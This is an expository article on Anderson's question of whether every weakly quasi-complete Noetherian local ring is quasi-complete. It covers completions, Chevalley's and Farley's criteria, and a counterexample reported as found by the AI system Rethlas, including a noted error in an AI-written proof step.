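# Dan Anderson's conjecture on quasi-complete local rings and its settlement by AI in 2026

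## Local rings and their completions

Dan Anderson's conjecture is a commutative algebra problem about Noetherian local rings, number systems that mathematicians use to study one prime number, or one point of a curve or surface, at a time. *Open problems in commutative ring theory* (Cahen, Fontana and colleagues, 2013) includes it as a question from the algebraist D. D. (Dan) Anderson of the University of Iowa, who asked whether every weakly quasi-complete ring is quasi-complete. Both conditions concern decreasing chains of ideals, but the weaker one covers only chains whose intersection is zero. In 2026 Rethlas, an AI system from a team led by Peking University, showed that the answer is no by finding a ring that meets the weaker condition but not the stronger one, as Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026) reported in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*. After human experts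 verified the proof, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) published it for algebraists in *On Some Open Problems in Commutative Algebra Resolved by Rethlas*.

### Rings, ideals and quotients

A commutative ring is a set with addition, subtraction and multiplication that obey the rules of school algebra, including ab = ba, and with an element 1. The integers Z form a ring. Division is not always possible in a ring, and the elements that have a multiplicative inverse are called units. The only units in Z are 1 and −1. A field is a ring in which 1 ≠ 0 and every nonzero element is a unit, such as the rational numbers or the complex numbers C. The polynomials k[X,Y] in two variables with coefficients in a field k also form a ring. A domain is a nonzero ring in which the product of two nonzero elements is never zero. Z is a domain, but the ring of hours on a clock, where 12 counts as 0, is not, since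 3·4 = 12.

An ideal of a ring R is a subset that contains 0, the sum of any two of its elements, and every product of one of its elements with an element of R. For example, the even numbers are an ideal of Z. The ideal generated by a and b, written (a,b), consists of all sums ra + sb with r and s in R. An ideal generated by a single element is called principal. Every ideal of Z is principal, but in k[X,Y] the ideal (X,Y), which consists of the polynomials without a constant term, is not principal, because a single generator would have to divide both X and Y. Only nonzero constants divide both, and (X,Y) contains none.

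The quotient R/I is the ring you get by treating two elements of R as equal whenever their difference lies in the ideal I. For example, hours on a 12-hour clock add as elements of Z/(12). In k[X,Y]/(Y), Y becomes zero, which leaves k[X]. Algebraists also call R/I a homomorphic image of R.

An ideal P other than R itself is prime if a product ab lies in P only when a or b does. It is maximal if no ideal lies strictly between P and R. P is prime exactly when R/P is a domain, and maximal exactly when R/P is a field (Milne 2020, *A Primer of Commutative Algebra*). In Z, for example, (5) is maximal, (0) is prime but not maximal, and (12) is not prime. In k[X,Y], the ideal (Y) is prime with quotient k[X], and the larger ideal (X,Y) is maximal with quotient k.

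A ring is Noetherian if every ideal in it has a finite set of generators. The ring of polynomials in infinitely many variables is not Noetherian, because no finite set generates the ideal of all polynomials with zero constant term. Milne proves that a ring is Noetherian exactly when every increasing chain of ideals eventually stops growing. Anderson's question is about decreasing chains, which can go on forever even in a Noetherian ring. In Z, for example, the chain (2) ⊃ (4) ⊃ (8) ⊃ ... never ends, and its intersection is zero.

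### Local rings, height and dimension

A ring is local if it has exactly one maximal ideal, usually written m. Every element outside m is then a unit. Z is not local, since (2), (3) and (5) are all maximal, but adding every fraction whose denominator is not divisible by 5 gives a local ring, Z₍₅₎. It contains 3/7 and −1/4 but not 1/5. A fraction in Z₍₅₎ has an inverse there unless 5 divides its numerator, so the multiples of 5 form the only maximal ideal.

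The same step works for polynomials. Allowing all polynomials in X and Y with a nonzero constant term as denominators gives k[X,Y] localized at the origin, which we call S. Its elements are the rational functions defined at (0,0), and its maximal ideal (X,Y) consists of those whose value there is zero. Some authors, including Cahen and colleagues, also use "local" for rings that are not Noetherian. Z₍₅₎ and S are Noetherian, and Anderson's question concerns only Noetherian rings.

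The height of a prime ideal P is the number of steps in the longest strictly increasing chain of prime ideals ending in P. The dimension of a local ring is the height of m. In Z₍₅₎ the only prime ideals are (0) and (5), so the dimension is 1. In S a longest chain is (0) ⊂ (X) ⊂ (X,Y), which has two steps, so the dimension is 2, as expected for a ring of functions on a plane. The height-one primes of S correspond to the irreducible curves through the origin.

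Z₍₅₎ is a discrete valuation ring, or DVR, the simplest kind of local ring after a field. A DVR is a Noetherian local domain whose maximal ideal is generated by one nonzero element t. Every nonzero element of a DVR is a unit times a power of t. For example, in Z₍₅₎ we can take t = 5, and 50/3 = 5²·(2/3). The only nonzero ideals are (1) ⊃ (t) ⊃ (t²) ⊃ .... S is not a DVR, because its maximal ideal needs two generators.

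### Unique factorization

A nonzero element is prime if it is not a unit and divides a product only when it divides one of the factors. Equivalently, the ideal it generates is prime. A unique factorization domain, or UFD, is a domain in which every nonzero nonunit is a product of prime elements. Z, k[X,Y], Z₍₅₎ and S are UFDs.

The usual example of failure is the ring of numbers a + b√−5 with a and b integers, where

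6 = 2·3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5).

The norm of a + b√−5, defined as a² + 5b², shows that these two factorizations differ. The norm of a product is the product of the norms. The numbers 2 and 3 have norms 4 and 9, and 1 ± √−5 both have norm 6, so if any of these four numbers were a product of two nonunits, at least one factor would have norm 2 or 3. No integers a and b give a² + 5b² = 2 or 3, so none of the four numbers factors further. The only units are 1 and −1, so neither 2 nor 3 is a unit multiple of 1 + √−5 or 1 − √−5. The number 2 divides the product (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5) but neither of its factors, so it is not prime.

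The failure of unique factorization in Z[√−5] can also be seen in its ideals. The ideal (2, 1 + √−5) is prime, because the quotient by it is the field with two elements, and it has height one. It is not principal. The norm of a generator would divide both 4 and 6, so it would be 1 or 2, but an element of norm 1 is a unit and no element has norm 2. In a Noetherian UFD, every prime ideal P of height one is principal. To see this, take a nonzero element of P and factor it into primes. One of the factors, say p, lies in P, so (p) is a nonzero prime ideal contained in P. Since P has height one, (p) = P. The counterexample to Anderson's question is a UFD whose completion contains a height-one prime that is not principal.

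### Distance and completion

In a Noetherian local ring R with maximal ideal m, let m^n be the ideal generated by all products of n elements of m. These ideals shrink as n grows, so elements of m^n for large n can be considered small. The lecture notes *Completion of rings and modules* define the distance between two different elements r and s as 1/2^n, where n is the largest exponent for which r − s lies in m^n. The choice of 2 is arbitrary. In Z₍₅₎, the distance from 7 to 57 is 1/4, because 50 is divisible by 25 but not by 125, and the distance from 0 to 1 is 1. The definition makes sense only if zero is the only element that lies in every power of m, and a theorem of Wolfgang Krull, proved in *Lecture 5-5* (2025), guarantees this for Noetherian local rings. Unlike in ordinary geometry, the two longest sides of every triangle are equal under this distance.

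A sequence in R is Cauchy if, for each n, all terms from some point on differ only by elements of m^n. Such a sequence may have no limit in R, just as the decimal approximations to √2 have no limit among the fractions. The completion of R, written R̂, adds the missing limits. Its elements are the Cauchy sequences of R, with two sequences counted as the same when their difference tends to zero. Equivalently, an element of R̂ is a list of residues, one in R/m, one in R/m², one in R/m³ and so on, each of which reduces to the one before. R sits inside R̂ as the constant sequences, and R is complete if it equals R̂. The completion is also a Noetherian local ring, with the same dimension as R.

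The completion of Z₍₅₎ is the ring Z₅ of 5-adic integers. Here closeness is agreement modulo a high power of 5, or in the words of Conrad, in *Hensel’s Lemma*, "congruences are approximations". Take the equation x² = −1, which has no solution among the fractions. Modulo 5 it has the solution 2, since 2² + 1 = 5. To improve this to a solution modulo 25, put x = 2 + 5y. Then x² + 1 is 5 + 20y plus a multiple of 25, which 25 divides exactly when 5 divides 1 + 4y, so y = 1 and x = 7. Next put x = 7 + 25y; the same calculation modulo 125 gives y = 2 and x = 57. One more round gives 182. The errors are

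2² + 1 = 5, 7² + 1 = 2·5², 57² + 1 = 26·5³, 182² + 1 = 53·5⁴.

Each step adds a multiple of the next power of 5, so 2, 7, 57, 182, ... is a Cauchy sequence. The number theory notes *Math 361* use it to motivate completion, since it converges in Z₅ to a square root of −1. The root is 2 + 1·5 + 2·5² + 1·5³ + 3·5⁴ + ..., and *A048898* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences lists further approximations. Any infinite string of digits from 0 to 4 gives a 5-adic integer in the same way. Z₅ is therefore uncountable, but Z₍₅₎ is countable, so a DVR need not be complete.

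The completion of S is the ring kX,Y of formal power series, which are infinite sums of terms cX^iY^j with no condition of convergence. Modulo (X,Y)^n every term of degree n or more vanishes, so a residue is a polynomial of degree at most n − 1. The next residue only adds terms of degree n, so a compatible list of residues determines a power series. The denominators in S add nothing new, because a polynomial with nonzero constant term already has an inverse among the power series, as in 1/(1 − X) = 1 + X + X² + ... . Completion again creates roots. If 2 is not zero in k, the series 1 + X/2 − X²/8 + X³/16 − ... is a square root of 1 + X, which has no square root in S.

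### What completion preserves

A quadratic equation with coefficients in R can have a solution in R̂ but none in R. This cannot happen with a linear equation, because R̂ is *faithfully flat* over R. Flatness means that if a finite system of linear equations has coefficients in R and zeros on the right-hand side, then its solutions in R̂ are all combinations, with coefficients in R̂, of solutions in R. "Faithfully" adds that a system with any right-hand sides from R has a solution in R if it has one in R̂. The rational numbers are flat over Z₍₅₎ but not faithfully flat, because 5x = 1 has a rational solution but none in Z₍₅₎. *Faithful Flatness* gives an equivalent condition, which is that the larger ring is flat and no ideal of R other than R itself generates all of it. Thus, for a, b and c in R, c lies in the ideal that a and b generate in R̂ only if it already lies in (a,b) in R, because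 membership means that the linear equation ax + by = c has a solution.

Completion also *commutes with quotients*. Dividing R by an ideal I and then completing gives the same ring as completing R and then dividing by the ideal that I generates in R̂. For S and I = (Y), both give k⟦X⟧. The fact is more useful when I is prime and the ideal it generates in R̂ is not. If 2 is not zero in k, the polynomial Y² − X²(1 + X) is prime in S, but 1 + X has a square root in k⟦X,Y⟧, so the polynomial factors there as (Y − X√(1+X))(Y + X√(1+X)). The quotient of S by this polynomial is therefore a domain whose completion has zero divisors. Jiang and colleagues use the same effect at the decisive step of the counterexample.

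Completion, by contrast, does not change the quotients R/m^k, since R/m^k and R̂/m^kR̂ are the same ring for every k. The proof of the Stacks Project's *Lemma 15.27.5* uses a more general form of this fact. So for any k, each element of R̂ is congruent to an element of R modulo m^kR̂. For example, one square root of −1 in Z₅ is congruent to 7 modulo 25. The case k = 1 shows that R and R̂ have the same residue field, which is the quotient by the maximal ideal.

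*Ideals of a complete Noetherian local ring are closed*. If a sequence of elements of an ideal J converges, its limit lies in J. Equivalently, an element that lies in J + m^k for every k lies in J. This follows from Krull's intersection theorem, applied to the quotient by J. Subrings need not be closed. For example, the polynomial ring k[X] is a subring of the power series ring kX that contains the sums 1, 1 + X, 1 + X + X², ... but not their limit.

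### Contraction of prime ideals

The contraction of an ideal P of R̂ is the ideal P ∩ R of R. If P is prime, so is P ∩ R, because whenever a product of two elements of R lies in P, one of them lies in P and hence in P ∩ R. Every prime ideal of R̂ therefore lies over one prime ideal of R, its contraction.

A nonzero prime ideal of the completion can contract to zero in S. Take k = C, so that S sits inside CX,Y. The prime ideal (Y) of CX,Y contracts to the prime ideal (Y) of S. Now let P be the ideal generated by Y − (e^X − 1), where e^X − 1 is the power series X + X²/2 + X³/6 + .... Geometrically, P describes the curve Y = e^X − 1 through the origin. P is nonzero, and it is prime because dividing by it replaces Y with e^X − 1 and leaves CX, which is a domain. But its contraction is zero. If a polynomial f(X,Y) lies in P, then f(X, e^X − 1) = 0, and this forces f = 0 because e^X satisfies no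 nontrivial polynomial equation with coefficients in C[X]. A fraction in S lies in P only if its numerator does, so P contains no nonzero fractions either.

Because R̂ is faithfully flat over R, the height of P ∩ R is at most the height of P. A height-one prime of R̂ therefore contracts either to zero, as the exponential curve does, or to a height-one prime of R.

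## Quasi-completeness, weak quasi-completeness and Anderson's question

### The two conditions

Let R be a Noetherian local ring with maximal ideal m. R is *quasi-complete* if for every decreasing chain of ideals I_1 ⊇ I_2 ⊇ I_3 ⊇ ... and every positive integer k there is an index s with

I_s ⊆ J + m^k, where J = I_1 ∩ I_2 ∩ I_3 ∩ ... .

R is *weakly quasi-complete* if this holds for every chain with J = 0. For such a chain, the condition becomes I_s ⊆ m^k.

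The index s may depend on both the chain and k. If one index works, so does every later one, because the ideals are decreasing. The inclusion means that every element of I_s lies within distance 1/2^k of some element of J. *The Hausdorff Completion of the Space of Closed Subsets of a Module* (Johnson and Johnson, 1995) expresses this using a distance between ideals, under which A and B are close if A + m^k = B + m^k for some large k. A chain meets the condition exactly when it converges to its intersection under this distance, as every chain does in a quasi-complete ring.

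A chain that eventually stops shrinking meets the condition trivially, since I_s = J for some s. If a chain shrinks forever and J = 0, every nonzero element eventually drops out, because otherwise it would lie in the intersection. Weak quasi-completeness also requires that, for each k, some I_s contain no elements outside m^k. There are usually infinitely many such elements, and they might drop out at different stages, so that every I_n still contains some.

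Every DVR is quasi-complete. Its nonzero ideals are the powers (t^j), so a decreasing chain of ideals that never stabilizes has zero intersection and, for every k, is eventually contained in (t^k). In particular, Z₍₅₎ is quasi-complete although it is not complete.

### Chevalley's theorem

Claude Chevalley proved in 1943 that complete local rings are quasi-complete. Anderson's *Quasi-complete Semilocal Rings and Modules*, a chapter of *Commutative Algebra* (Fontana, Frisch and Glaz, 2014), starts from this theorem.

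Chevalley stated the theorem for chains with zero intersection and used it to compare distances. Suppose a complete local ring R lies inside a larger Noetherian local ring R′ whose maximal ideal m′ satisfies m′ ∩ R = m. We can measure the distance of an element of R from zero by powers of m or by powers of m′. Since m^k lies in m′^k, elements close to zero in R are also close to zero in R′. For the converse, let I_n = m′^n ∩ R. These ideals decrease, and their intersection is zero by Krull's theorem for R′. By Chevalley's theorem, each m^k contains some I_s, so elements close enough to zero in R′ are close to zero in R.

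The proof of the theorem approximates an element of the chain step by step, much like the calculation of √−1 in Z₅. Let R be complete, and take a decreasing chain of ideals I_n with zero intersection. Decreasing chains of ideals in R/m^k eventually stop changing, because each m^i/m^(i+1) is a finite-dimensional vector space over the field R/m. So for each k we can choose an index s_k after which I_n + m^k no longer changes, with s_1 < s_2 < s_3 < ... .

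Now let x be any element of I_(s_k). The aim is to show that x lies in m^k.

1. Since I_(s_k) lies in I_(s_(k+1)) + m^k, we can write x = y_1 + a_0 with y_1 in I_(s_(k+1)) and a_0 in m^k.
2. In the same way, y_1 = y_2 + a_1 with y_2 in I_(s_(k+2)) and a_1 in m^(k+1). After n such steps, x = y_n + (a_0 + a_1 + ... + a_(n−1)), with each a_i in m^(k+i).
3. The terms a_i tend to zero, so the sums in brackets form a Cauchy sequence. Because R is complete, they have a limit a, which lies in m^k because ideals are closed.
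4. The elements y_n therefore converge to x − a. For any fixed j, all y_n from some point on lie in I_j, so the limit x − a lies in I_j too. Hence x − a is in every ideal of the chain, which means that it is zero, and x = a lies in m^k.

The proof uses completeness only once, in step 3, to find the limit a. For a chain with nonzero intersection J, we can apply the same argument to R/J, which is complete because R is.

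### Quasi-complete rings that are not complete

The definition of quasi-completeness uses only inclusions, sums, intersections and powers of ideals. If the ideals of two local rings correspond in a way that preserves all of these, either both rings are quasi-complete or neither is. The ideals of Z₍₅₎ and its completion Z₅ correspond in this way, since the only ideals in either ring are the zero ideal and the powers of (5). But Z₅ is complete and Z₍₅₎ is not, so Anderson points out that completeness cannot be defined in terms of ideals alone.

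Anderson's chapter in Fontana and colleagues' volume also gives a two-dimensional example. The ring consists of fractions of polynomials in X over the 5-adic integers Z₅, with denominators outside the ideal (5, X). This local ring contains only rational functions, so it is not complete. Its completion is the power series ring Z₅X. By the Weierstrass preparation theorem, every nonzero power series over Z₅ is a polynomial times a unit. Every ideal of the completion therefore has generators in the smaller ring, and the ideals of the two rings correspond. The completion is quasi-complete by Chevalley's theorem, so the smaller ring is too.

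We can ask for the same condition on pairs of elements of R, replacing ideals with submodules, which are sets of pairs closed under addition and under multiplication by elements of R. This condition fails even for Z₍₅₎. Let a_1, a_2, ... be the approximations 2, 7, 57, 182, ... to a square root of −1, and let C_n be the set of pairs (u,v) for which 5^n divides v − a_n·u. These sets decrease because a_(n+1) and a_n differ by a multiple of 5^n. A pair in all of them satisfies v² = −u², which for fractions implies u = v = 0, so the intersection is zero. But each C_n contains (1, a_n), and 5 does not divide 1, so no C_n consists only of multiples of 5. Johnson and Johnson proved that the condition holds for pairs only if R is complete.

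### A ring that is not weakly quasi-complete

The two-dimensional example above works because Z₅ is complete. The DVR k[X] localized at (X) is not complete, and adjoining a variable Y to it in the same way gives S, the ring k[X,Y] localized at the origin. The following chain shows that S is not even weakly quasi-complete.

Let φ(X) = c_1X + c_2X² + c_3X³ + ... be a power series without constant term that is transcendental over k(X), meaning that p(X,φ(X)) is nonzero for every nonzero polynomial p(X,Y). Let φ_n be the polynomial that consists of the terms of φ of degree less than n, and let

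I_n = (Y − φ_n, X^n).

For example, if k = C and φ = e^X − 1, the chain starts with

I_1 = (Y, X), I_2 = (Y − X, X²), I_3 = (Y − X − X²/2, X³).

**The chain decreases.** Since φ_(n+1) = φ_n + c_nX^n, the generator Y − φ_(n+1) of I_(n+1) equals (Y − φ_n) − c_nX^n, which lies in I_n. The other generator, X^(n+1), is a multiple of X^n, so it also lies in I_n.

**Its intersection is zero.** Dividing S by I_n replaces Y with φ_n and X^n with 0, which leaves k[X]/(X^n). So an element f of S lies in I_n exactly when X^n divides f(X,φ_n(X)). Since φ and φ_n differ by a multiple of X^n, this happens exactly when X^n divides f(X,φ(X)). If f lies in every I_n, then every power of X divides the power series f(X,φ(X)), so the series is zero. Since φ is transcendental, f is zero, as with the exponential curve.

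**No I_n is contained in m².** The element Y − φ_n of I_n has linear part Y when n = 1 and Y − c_1X when n ≥ 2. The coefficient of Y is 1 in both cases, so Y − φ_n is not in m². Weak quasi-completeness therefore fails for k = 2 in the definition.

Geometrically, I_n consists of the functions whose restriction to the curve Y = φ(X) vanishes to order at least n at the origin. In the exponential example, Y − X restricts to X²/2 + X³/6 + ... on the curve, so it belongs to I_2 but not to I_3. Its replacement Y − X − X²/2 belongs to I_3 but not to I_4. Every nonzero function in S lies outside I_n for large enough n, but each I_n contains a function outside m².

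The chain also shows why Chevalley's comparison of distances needs a complete ring. Substituting φ(X) for Y embeds S in kX, and I_n consists of the elements of S that are divisible by X^n in kX. The elements Y − φ_n tend to zero in kX but all stay at distance 1/2 from zero in S. In the completion kX,Y they converge to Y − φ, and the ideals generated by the I_n intersect in (Y − φ), in agreement with Chevalley's theorem. This ideal is nonzero, but its contraction to S is zero.

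The exponential series needs a field that contains the rational numbers, but for any field k we can take

φ = X + X² + X⁶ + X²⁴ + X¹²⁰ + ...,

where the exponents are the factorials. To see that φ is transcendental, suppose that p(X,φ) = 0 for a nonzero polynomial p of degree D in X and d in Y. Let σ_N be the sum of the first N terms of φ. It differs from φ by a multiple of X^((N+1)!), so X^((N+1)!) divides p(X,σ_N). But the degree of p(X,σ_N) is at most D + d·N!, which is less than (N+1)! once N ≥ D + d. So p(X,σ_N) = 0 for all these N. As a polynomial in Y, p then has infinitely many roots, which is impossible.

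With more than two variables, the ideals (Y − φ_n) + m^n form a chain that violates weak quasi-completeness for the same reason. Polynomial rings in two or more variables, localized at the origin, are therefore never weakly quasi-complete.

### Quotients

A ring R is quasi-complete exactly when its quotient R/J is weakly quasi-complete for every proper ideal J.

Suppose first that every such quotient is weakly quasi-complete, and take any chain I_1 ⊇ I_2 ⊇ ... in R with intersection J. If J = R, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, the ideals I_n/J form a chain in R/J with intersection zero, so for each k there is an s such that I_s/J lies in the k-th power of the maximal ideal of R/J. That power is (m^k + J)/J, so I_s ⊆ J + m^k.

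Conversely, let R be quasi-complete, and take a chain in R/J with zero intersection. It comes from a chain of ideals I_n of R that contain J and have J as their intersection. For each k, quasi-completeness gives an s with I_s ⊆ J + m^k. Dividing by J gives the weak condition in R/J.

The question is therefore whether weak quasi-completeness passes from a ring to its quotients. Quasi-completeness does, because a quotient of R/J is also a quotient of R. This argument does not work for the weak condition. A chain in R/J with zero intersection comes from a chain in R with intersection J, and the weak condition on R does not apply to that chain unless J is zero.

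The argument can be repaired if each I_n contains a smaller ideal I′_n with I′_n + J = I_n, and the ideals I′_n are decreasing with zero intersection. If R is weakly quasi-complete, some I′_s then lies in m^k, so I_s = I′_s + J lies in J + m^k, as required. So if a quotient of a weakly quasi-complete ring fails the condition, no such ideals exist for the failing chain.

Among domains, a counterexample must have dimension at least two. In a one-dimensional local domain R, the only prime ideal containing a proper nonzero ideal J is m, so J contains a power of m. Every decreasing chain of ideals in R/J then stabilizes, so R/J is quasi-complete. The two conditions on R are therefore equivalent. In dimension two, a weakly quasi-complete ring with S as a quotient would be a counterexample. The ring that Rethlas found has dimension two, but the quotient that fails the condition is not S.

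### Anderson's question

The name "quasi-complete" dates back at least to E. W. Johnson's *A note on quasi-complete local rings* (1970). It fits because a ring is quasi-complete exactly when its set of ideals is complete under the distance between ideals. In *A note on semilocal rings*, Johnny A. Johnson (1976) proved one direction, that the condition on chains holds if the set of ideals is complete.

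Daniel D. Anderson was an Iowan who studied under the algebraist Irving Kaplansky. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Daniel D. Anderson* lists 36 doctoral students whom he supervised. The University of Iowa (2017) reported that he had written more than 200 papers by the time the American Mathematical Society named him a fellow, some of them with his twin brother, also a mathematician. He died in 2022, according to a May 5 notice in the University of Iowa Department of Mathematics' *Articles from May 2022* (2022). Rethlas answered his question four years later.

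In his 2014 chapter, Anderson collects 16 equivalent descriptions of quasi-complete local rings and remarks that he knew of no weakly quasi-complete local ring that was not quasi-complete. The problem list by Cahen and colleagues in the same volume includes two questions from him under number 8. The first (8a) is "Is a weakly quasi-complete ring quasi-complete?" The second (8b) is whether polynomial rings in two or more variables over a field, localized at the origin, are quasi-complete or weakly quasi-complete.

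Anderson made a conjecture only about 8b, namely that these rings are never weakly quasi-complete. He had proved it for countable fields by counting prime ideals, using his criterion that a local domain is weakly quasi-complete exactly when no nonzero prime ideal of its completion contracts to zero. If k is countable, S has only countably many height-one primes. Its completion kX,Y has uncountably many, including (Y − ψ) for every power series ψ(X) without constant term. If none of them contracted to zero, each would contract to a height-one prime of S, so uncountably many would contract to the same prime (p). They would all be minimal over p, but an ideal in a Noetherian ring has only finitely many minimal primes.

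Farley's *Quasi-completeness and Localizations of Polynomial Domains* (2016) proved the conjecture for all fields by reducing the general case to Anderson's countable case. Every field k contains a smallest subfield K, which is countable, so Anderson's result gives a nonzero power series f(X,Y) over K with no constant term and no nonzero polynomial multiple over K. Suppose fg were a nonzero polynomial for some power series g over k. Farley writes the coefficients of g in a basis of k as a vector space over K. Since the coefficients of f lie in K, multiplication by f acts on each coordinate of g separately. At least one coordinate would then be a power series over K whose product with f is a nonzero polynomial, contradicting the choice of f. So f has no nonzero polynomial multiple over k either, and Farley deduces that some prime ideal containing f contracts to zero. The chain built from the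 factorial series gives the same result without a countability argument.

Farley's theorem does not answer 8a, because the localized polynomial rings fail both conditions. Jiang and colleagues called 8a "Anderson's conjecture" when they published the counterexample to it, although it is only a question in the 2014 list.

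## How the completion shows whether a ring is weakly quasi-complete

### The generic formal fiber

The failing chain in S, the ring k[X,Y] localized at the origin, comes from (Y − φ), a nonzero prime ideal of the completion that contracts to zero. Every local domain that is not weakly quasi-complete has such a prime ideal in its completion, so we can test for weak quasi-completeness by checking prime ideals instead of chains.

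Let R be a Noetherian local domain with completion R̂. The *generic formal fiber* of R is the set of prime ideals of R̂ whose contraction to R is zero. Jiang and colleagues define it instead as the ring you get from R̂ by making every nonzero element of R invertible. The prime ideals of that ring correspond to the members of the set.

If Q is in the generic formal fiber, so is every prime ideal inside Q, since any element of R it contains is also in Q. When one member P contains all the others, algebraists say that the fiber is local with maximal ideal P. For example, *Semilocal Generic Formal Fibers* shows that some local domain has the completion Cx,y,z/(xy) and a generic formal fiber that is local with maximal ideal (x,y). Since xy = 0 in this completion, every prime ideal contains x or y, and the only ones inside (x,y) are the fiber's three members, (x), (y) and (x,y).

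The generic formal fiber is never empty, because it contains every minimal prime of R̂ (a prime ideal that contains no smaller prime ideal). Let r be a nonzero element of R. Since R is a domain, multiplication by r is injective on R. By flatness it is also injective on R̂, so r is not a zero divisor there. Every element of a minimal prime of a Noetherian ring is a zero divisor, so no minimal prime of R̂ contains r.

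The fiber is *trivial* if the zero ideal is its only member. R̂ is then a domain, because its zero ideal is prime. The generic formal fiber of a DVR is trivial because the only nonzero prime ideal of its completion is (t), and t lies in the DVR. The fiber of S is not trivial, since it contains (Y − φ).

### Farley's criterion

A Noetherian local domain is weakly quasi-complete exactly when every nonzero prime ideal of its completion contracts to a nonzero ideal of the domain. Equivalently, the domain's generic formal fiber is trivial.

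Ju and colleagues call this Farley's criterion because they cite it from Proposition 1 of Farley's paper, but Farley credits it to Anderson's 2014 chapter. The proof below mostly follows an answer by OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 Pro, reproduced in an appendix of Ju and colleagues' preprint. Here m̂ is the maximal ideal of R̂, and IR̂ is the ideal that an ideal I of R generates in R̂.

**A prime ideal with zero contraction gives a failing chain.** Suppose that P is a nonzero prime ideal of R̂ and P ∩ R = 0. Let

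I_n = (P + m̂^n) ∩ R.

These ideals decrease. Any element in all of them lies in P + m̂^n for every n, so it lies in P because ideals of R̂ are closed. It also lies in R, so it is zero.

To show that some power of m contains none of the ideals I_n, take a nonzero element x of P. By Krull's theorem, some power m̂^k does not contain x. For each n, choose an element r_n of R that is congruent to x modulo m̂^n. Since x is in P and r_n − x is in m̂^n, r_n lies in I_n. If n ≥ k, r_n is not in m^k, because otherwise x would be in m̂^k. So I_n is not contained in m^k for any n ≥ k. The earlier ideals contain I_k, so they are not contained in m^k either, and the chain violates weak quasi-completeness.

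For S and P = (Y − φ), this construction gives the chain (Y − φ_n, X^n). Taking the quotient of kX,Y by P replaces Y with φ(X) and sends m̂^n to the ideal (X^n) of kX. An element f of S therefore lies in P + m̂^n exactly when X^n divides f(X,φ(X)), which is also the condition for f to lie in (Y − φ_n, X^n). If we take x = Y − φ, the polynomials Y − φ_n can serve as the approximations r_n.

**A failing chain gives a prime ideal with zero contraction.** Suppose R is not weakly quasi-complete. Then some decreasing chain of ideals I_n has zero intersection, but for some k, no I_n lies in m^k. The proof first constructs a nonzero element c of R̂ that lies in every I_nR̂.

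1. For each r ≥ k, consider the images of the ideals I_n in R/m^r. Decreasing chains in this quotient eventually stop changing, so the images are all equal to some ideal J_r from some point on. J_k is not zero, because no I_n lies in m^k.
2. The map from R/m^(r+1) to R/m^r sends J_(r+1) onto J_r, since for large n both are images of the same I_n. So we can start with a nonzero element c_k of J_k, choose an element c_(k+1) of J_(k+1) that reduces to it, and continue in this way.
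3. The residues c_k, c_(k+1), c_(k+2), ... are compatible, so they define an element c of R̂. It is not in m̂^k, because c_k is not zero.
4. Fix n. For every r ≥ k, J_r lies in the image of I_n, so c is congruent modulo m̂^r to an element of I_n. Thus c lies in I_nR̂ + m̂^r for every r, and since ideals of R̂ are closed, c lies in I_nR̂.

Now let s be a multiple of c that lies in R. For every n, s lies in I_nR̂ and therefore, by faithful flatness, in I_n. Hence s = 0, so the ideal cR̂ is nonzero but contracts to zero in R.

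We still need a prime ideal that contains c and contracts to zero. Ju and colleagues' appendix only asserts that one exists, and the following argument is from Anderson. Let P be maximal among the ideals of R̂ that contain c and contract to zero. Such an ideal exists because R̂ is Noetherian. Suppose that xy lies in P but neither x nor y does. Since P is maximal, the larger ideals P + xR̂ and P + yR̂ contain nonzero elements r and s of R, respectively. Then rs lies in P because (P + xR̂)(P + yR̂) ⊆ P. But rs is nonzero because R is a domain, which contradicts P ∩ R = 0. Therefore P is prime.

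Applying this construction to the chain (Y − φ_n, X^n) in S recovers the curve. The ideals that the chain generates in kX,Y intersect in (Y − φ), so c is a multiple of Y − φ. The chain fails for k = 2, so c is not in m̂² and must be a unit times Y − φ. The only prime ideal strictly containing (Y − φ) is m̂, which contracts to m, so P = (Y − φ).

### Rings with zero divisors

The last step of the proof requires R to be a domain, since otherwise rs could be zero. GPT-5.4 Pro's version of this half of the criterion covered all Noetherian local rings, but it is false in that generality.

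Adjoining to S an element e with e² = 0 gives the ring S[e]/(e²), whose elements have the form a + be with a and b in S. It is a Noetherian local ring with maximal ideal (X, Y, e), and its completion is kX, Y[e]/(e²). Every prime ideal of the completion contains e, because e² = 0. Since e is a nonzero element of S[e]/(e²), each of these primes has a nonzero contraction to S[e]/(e²).

But the ring is not weakly quasi-complete. Multiplying the failing chain I_n = (Y − φ_n, X^n) of S by e gives the sets eI_n, which are ideals of S[e]/(e²) because (a + a′e)be = abe. They decrease, and their intersection is zero because the ideals I_n have zero intersection in S. The third power of the maximal ideal consists of the elements a + be with a in (X,Y)³ and b in (X,Y)². It contains no eI_n, because e(Y − φ_n) is in eI_n and Y − φ_n is not in (X,Y)².

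The first part of the proof still works for this chain. It gives the limit element c = e(Y − φ), up to a unit, and the ideal that c generates contracts to zero. But every prime ideal containing c also contains e. The mistake does not affect GPT-5.4 Pro's answer to Anderson's question, which uses this half of the criterion only for a domain.

Anderson's version for all Noetherian local rings replaces prime ideals with arbitrary ideals. A Noetherian local ring R is weakly quasi-complete exactly when every nonzero ideal of R̂ has a nonzero contraction. The proof above shows this because its first half does not use the assumption that P is prime, and its second half constructs the ideal cR̂ before using the assumption that R is a domain.

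Together with the quotient criterion, this shows that R is quasi-complete exactly when every ideal of R̂ has a set of generators in R. Let J be a proper ideal of R. The completion of R/J is R̂/JR̂, and its nonzero ideals correspond to the ideals B of R̂ that are strictly larger than JR̂. So R/J is weakly quasi-complete exactly when each such B contains an element of R outside J. Suppose this holds for every J. Let B be any proper ideal of R̂, and let J = B ∩ R. Then B contains JR̂ but no element of R outside J, so B = JR̂ and B has a set of generators in R. Conversely, if every ideal of R̂ has generators in R, then any ideal B strictly larger than JR̂ must have a generator in R that is not in J.

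R is therefore weakly quasi-complete if every nonzero ideal of R̂ contains a nonzero element of R, and quasi-complete if every ideal of R̂ contains enough elements of R to generate it. Anderson also proves that R is quasi-complete exactly when every element of R̂ is a unit of R̂ times an element of R. Z₍₅₎ meets this condition because every nonzero 5-adic integer is a unit times a power of 5.

### One-dimensional domains

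A Noetherian local domain is *analytically irreducible* if its completion is also a domain. Every weakly quasi-complete local domain has this property, because its generic formal fiber is trivial. The converse is false in dimension two, because the completion of S is the domain kX,Y but S is not weakly quasi-complete.

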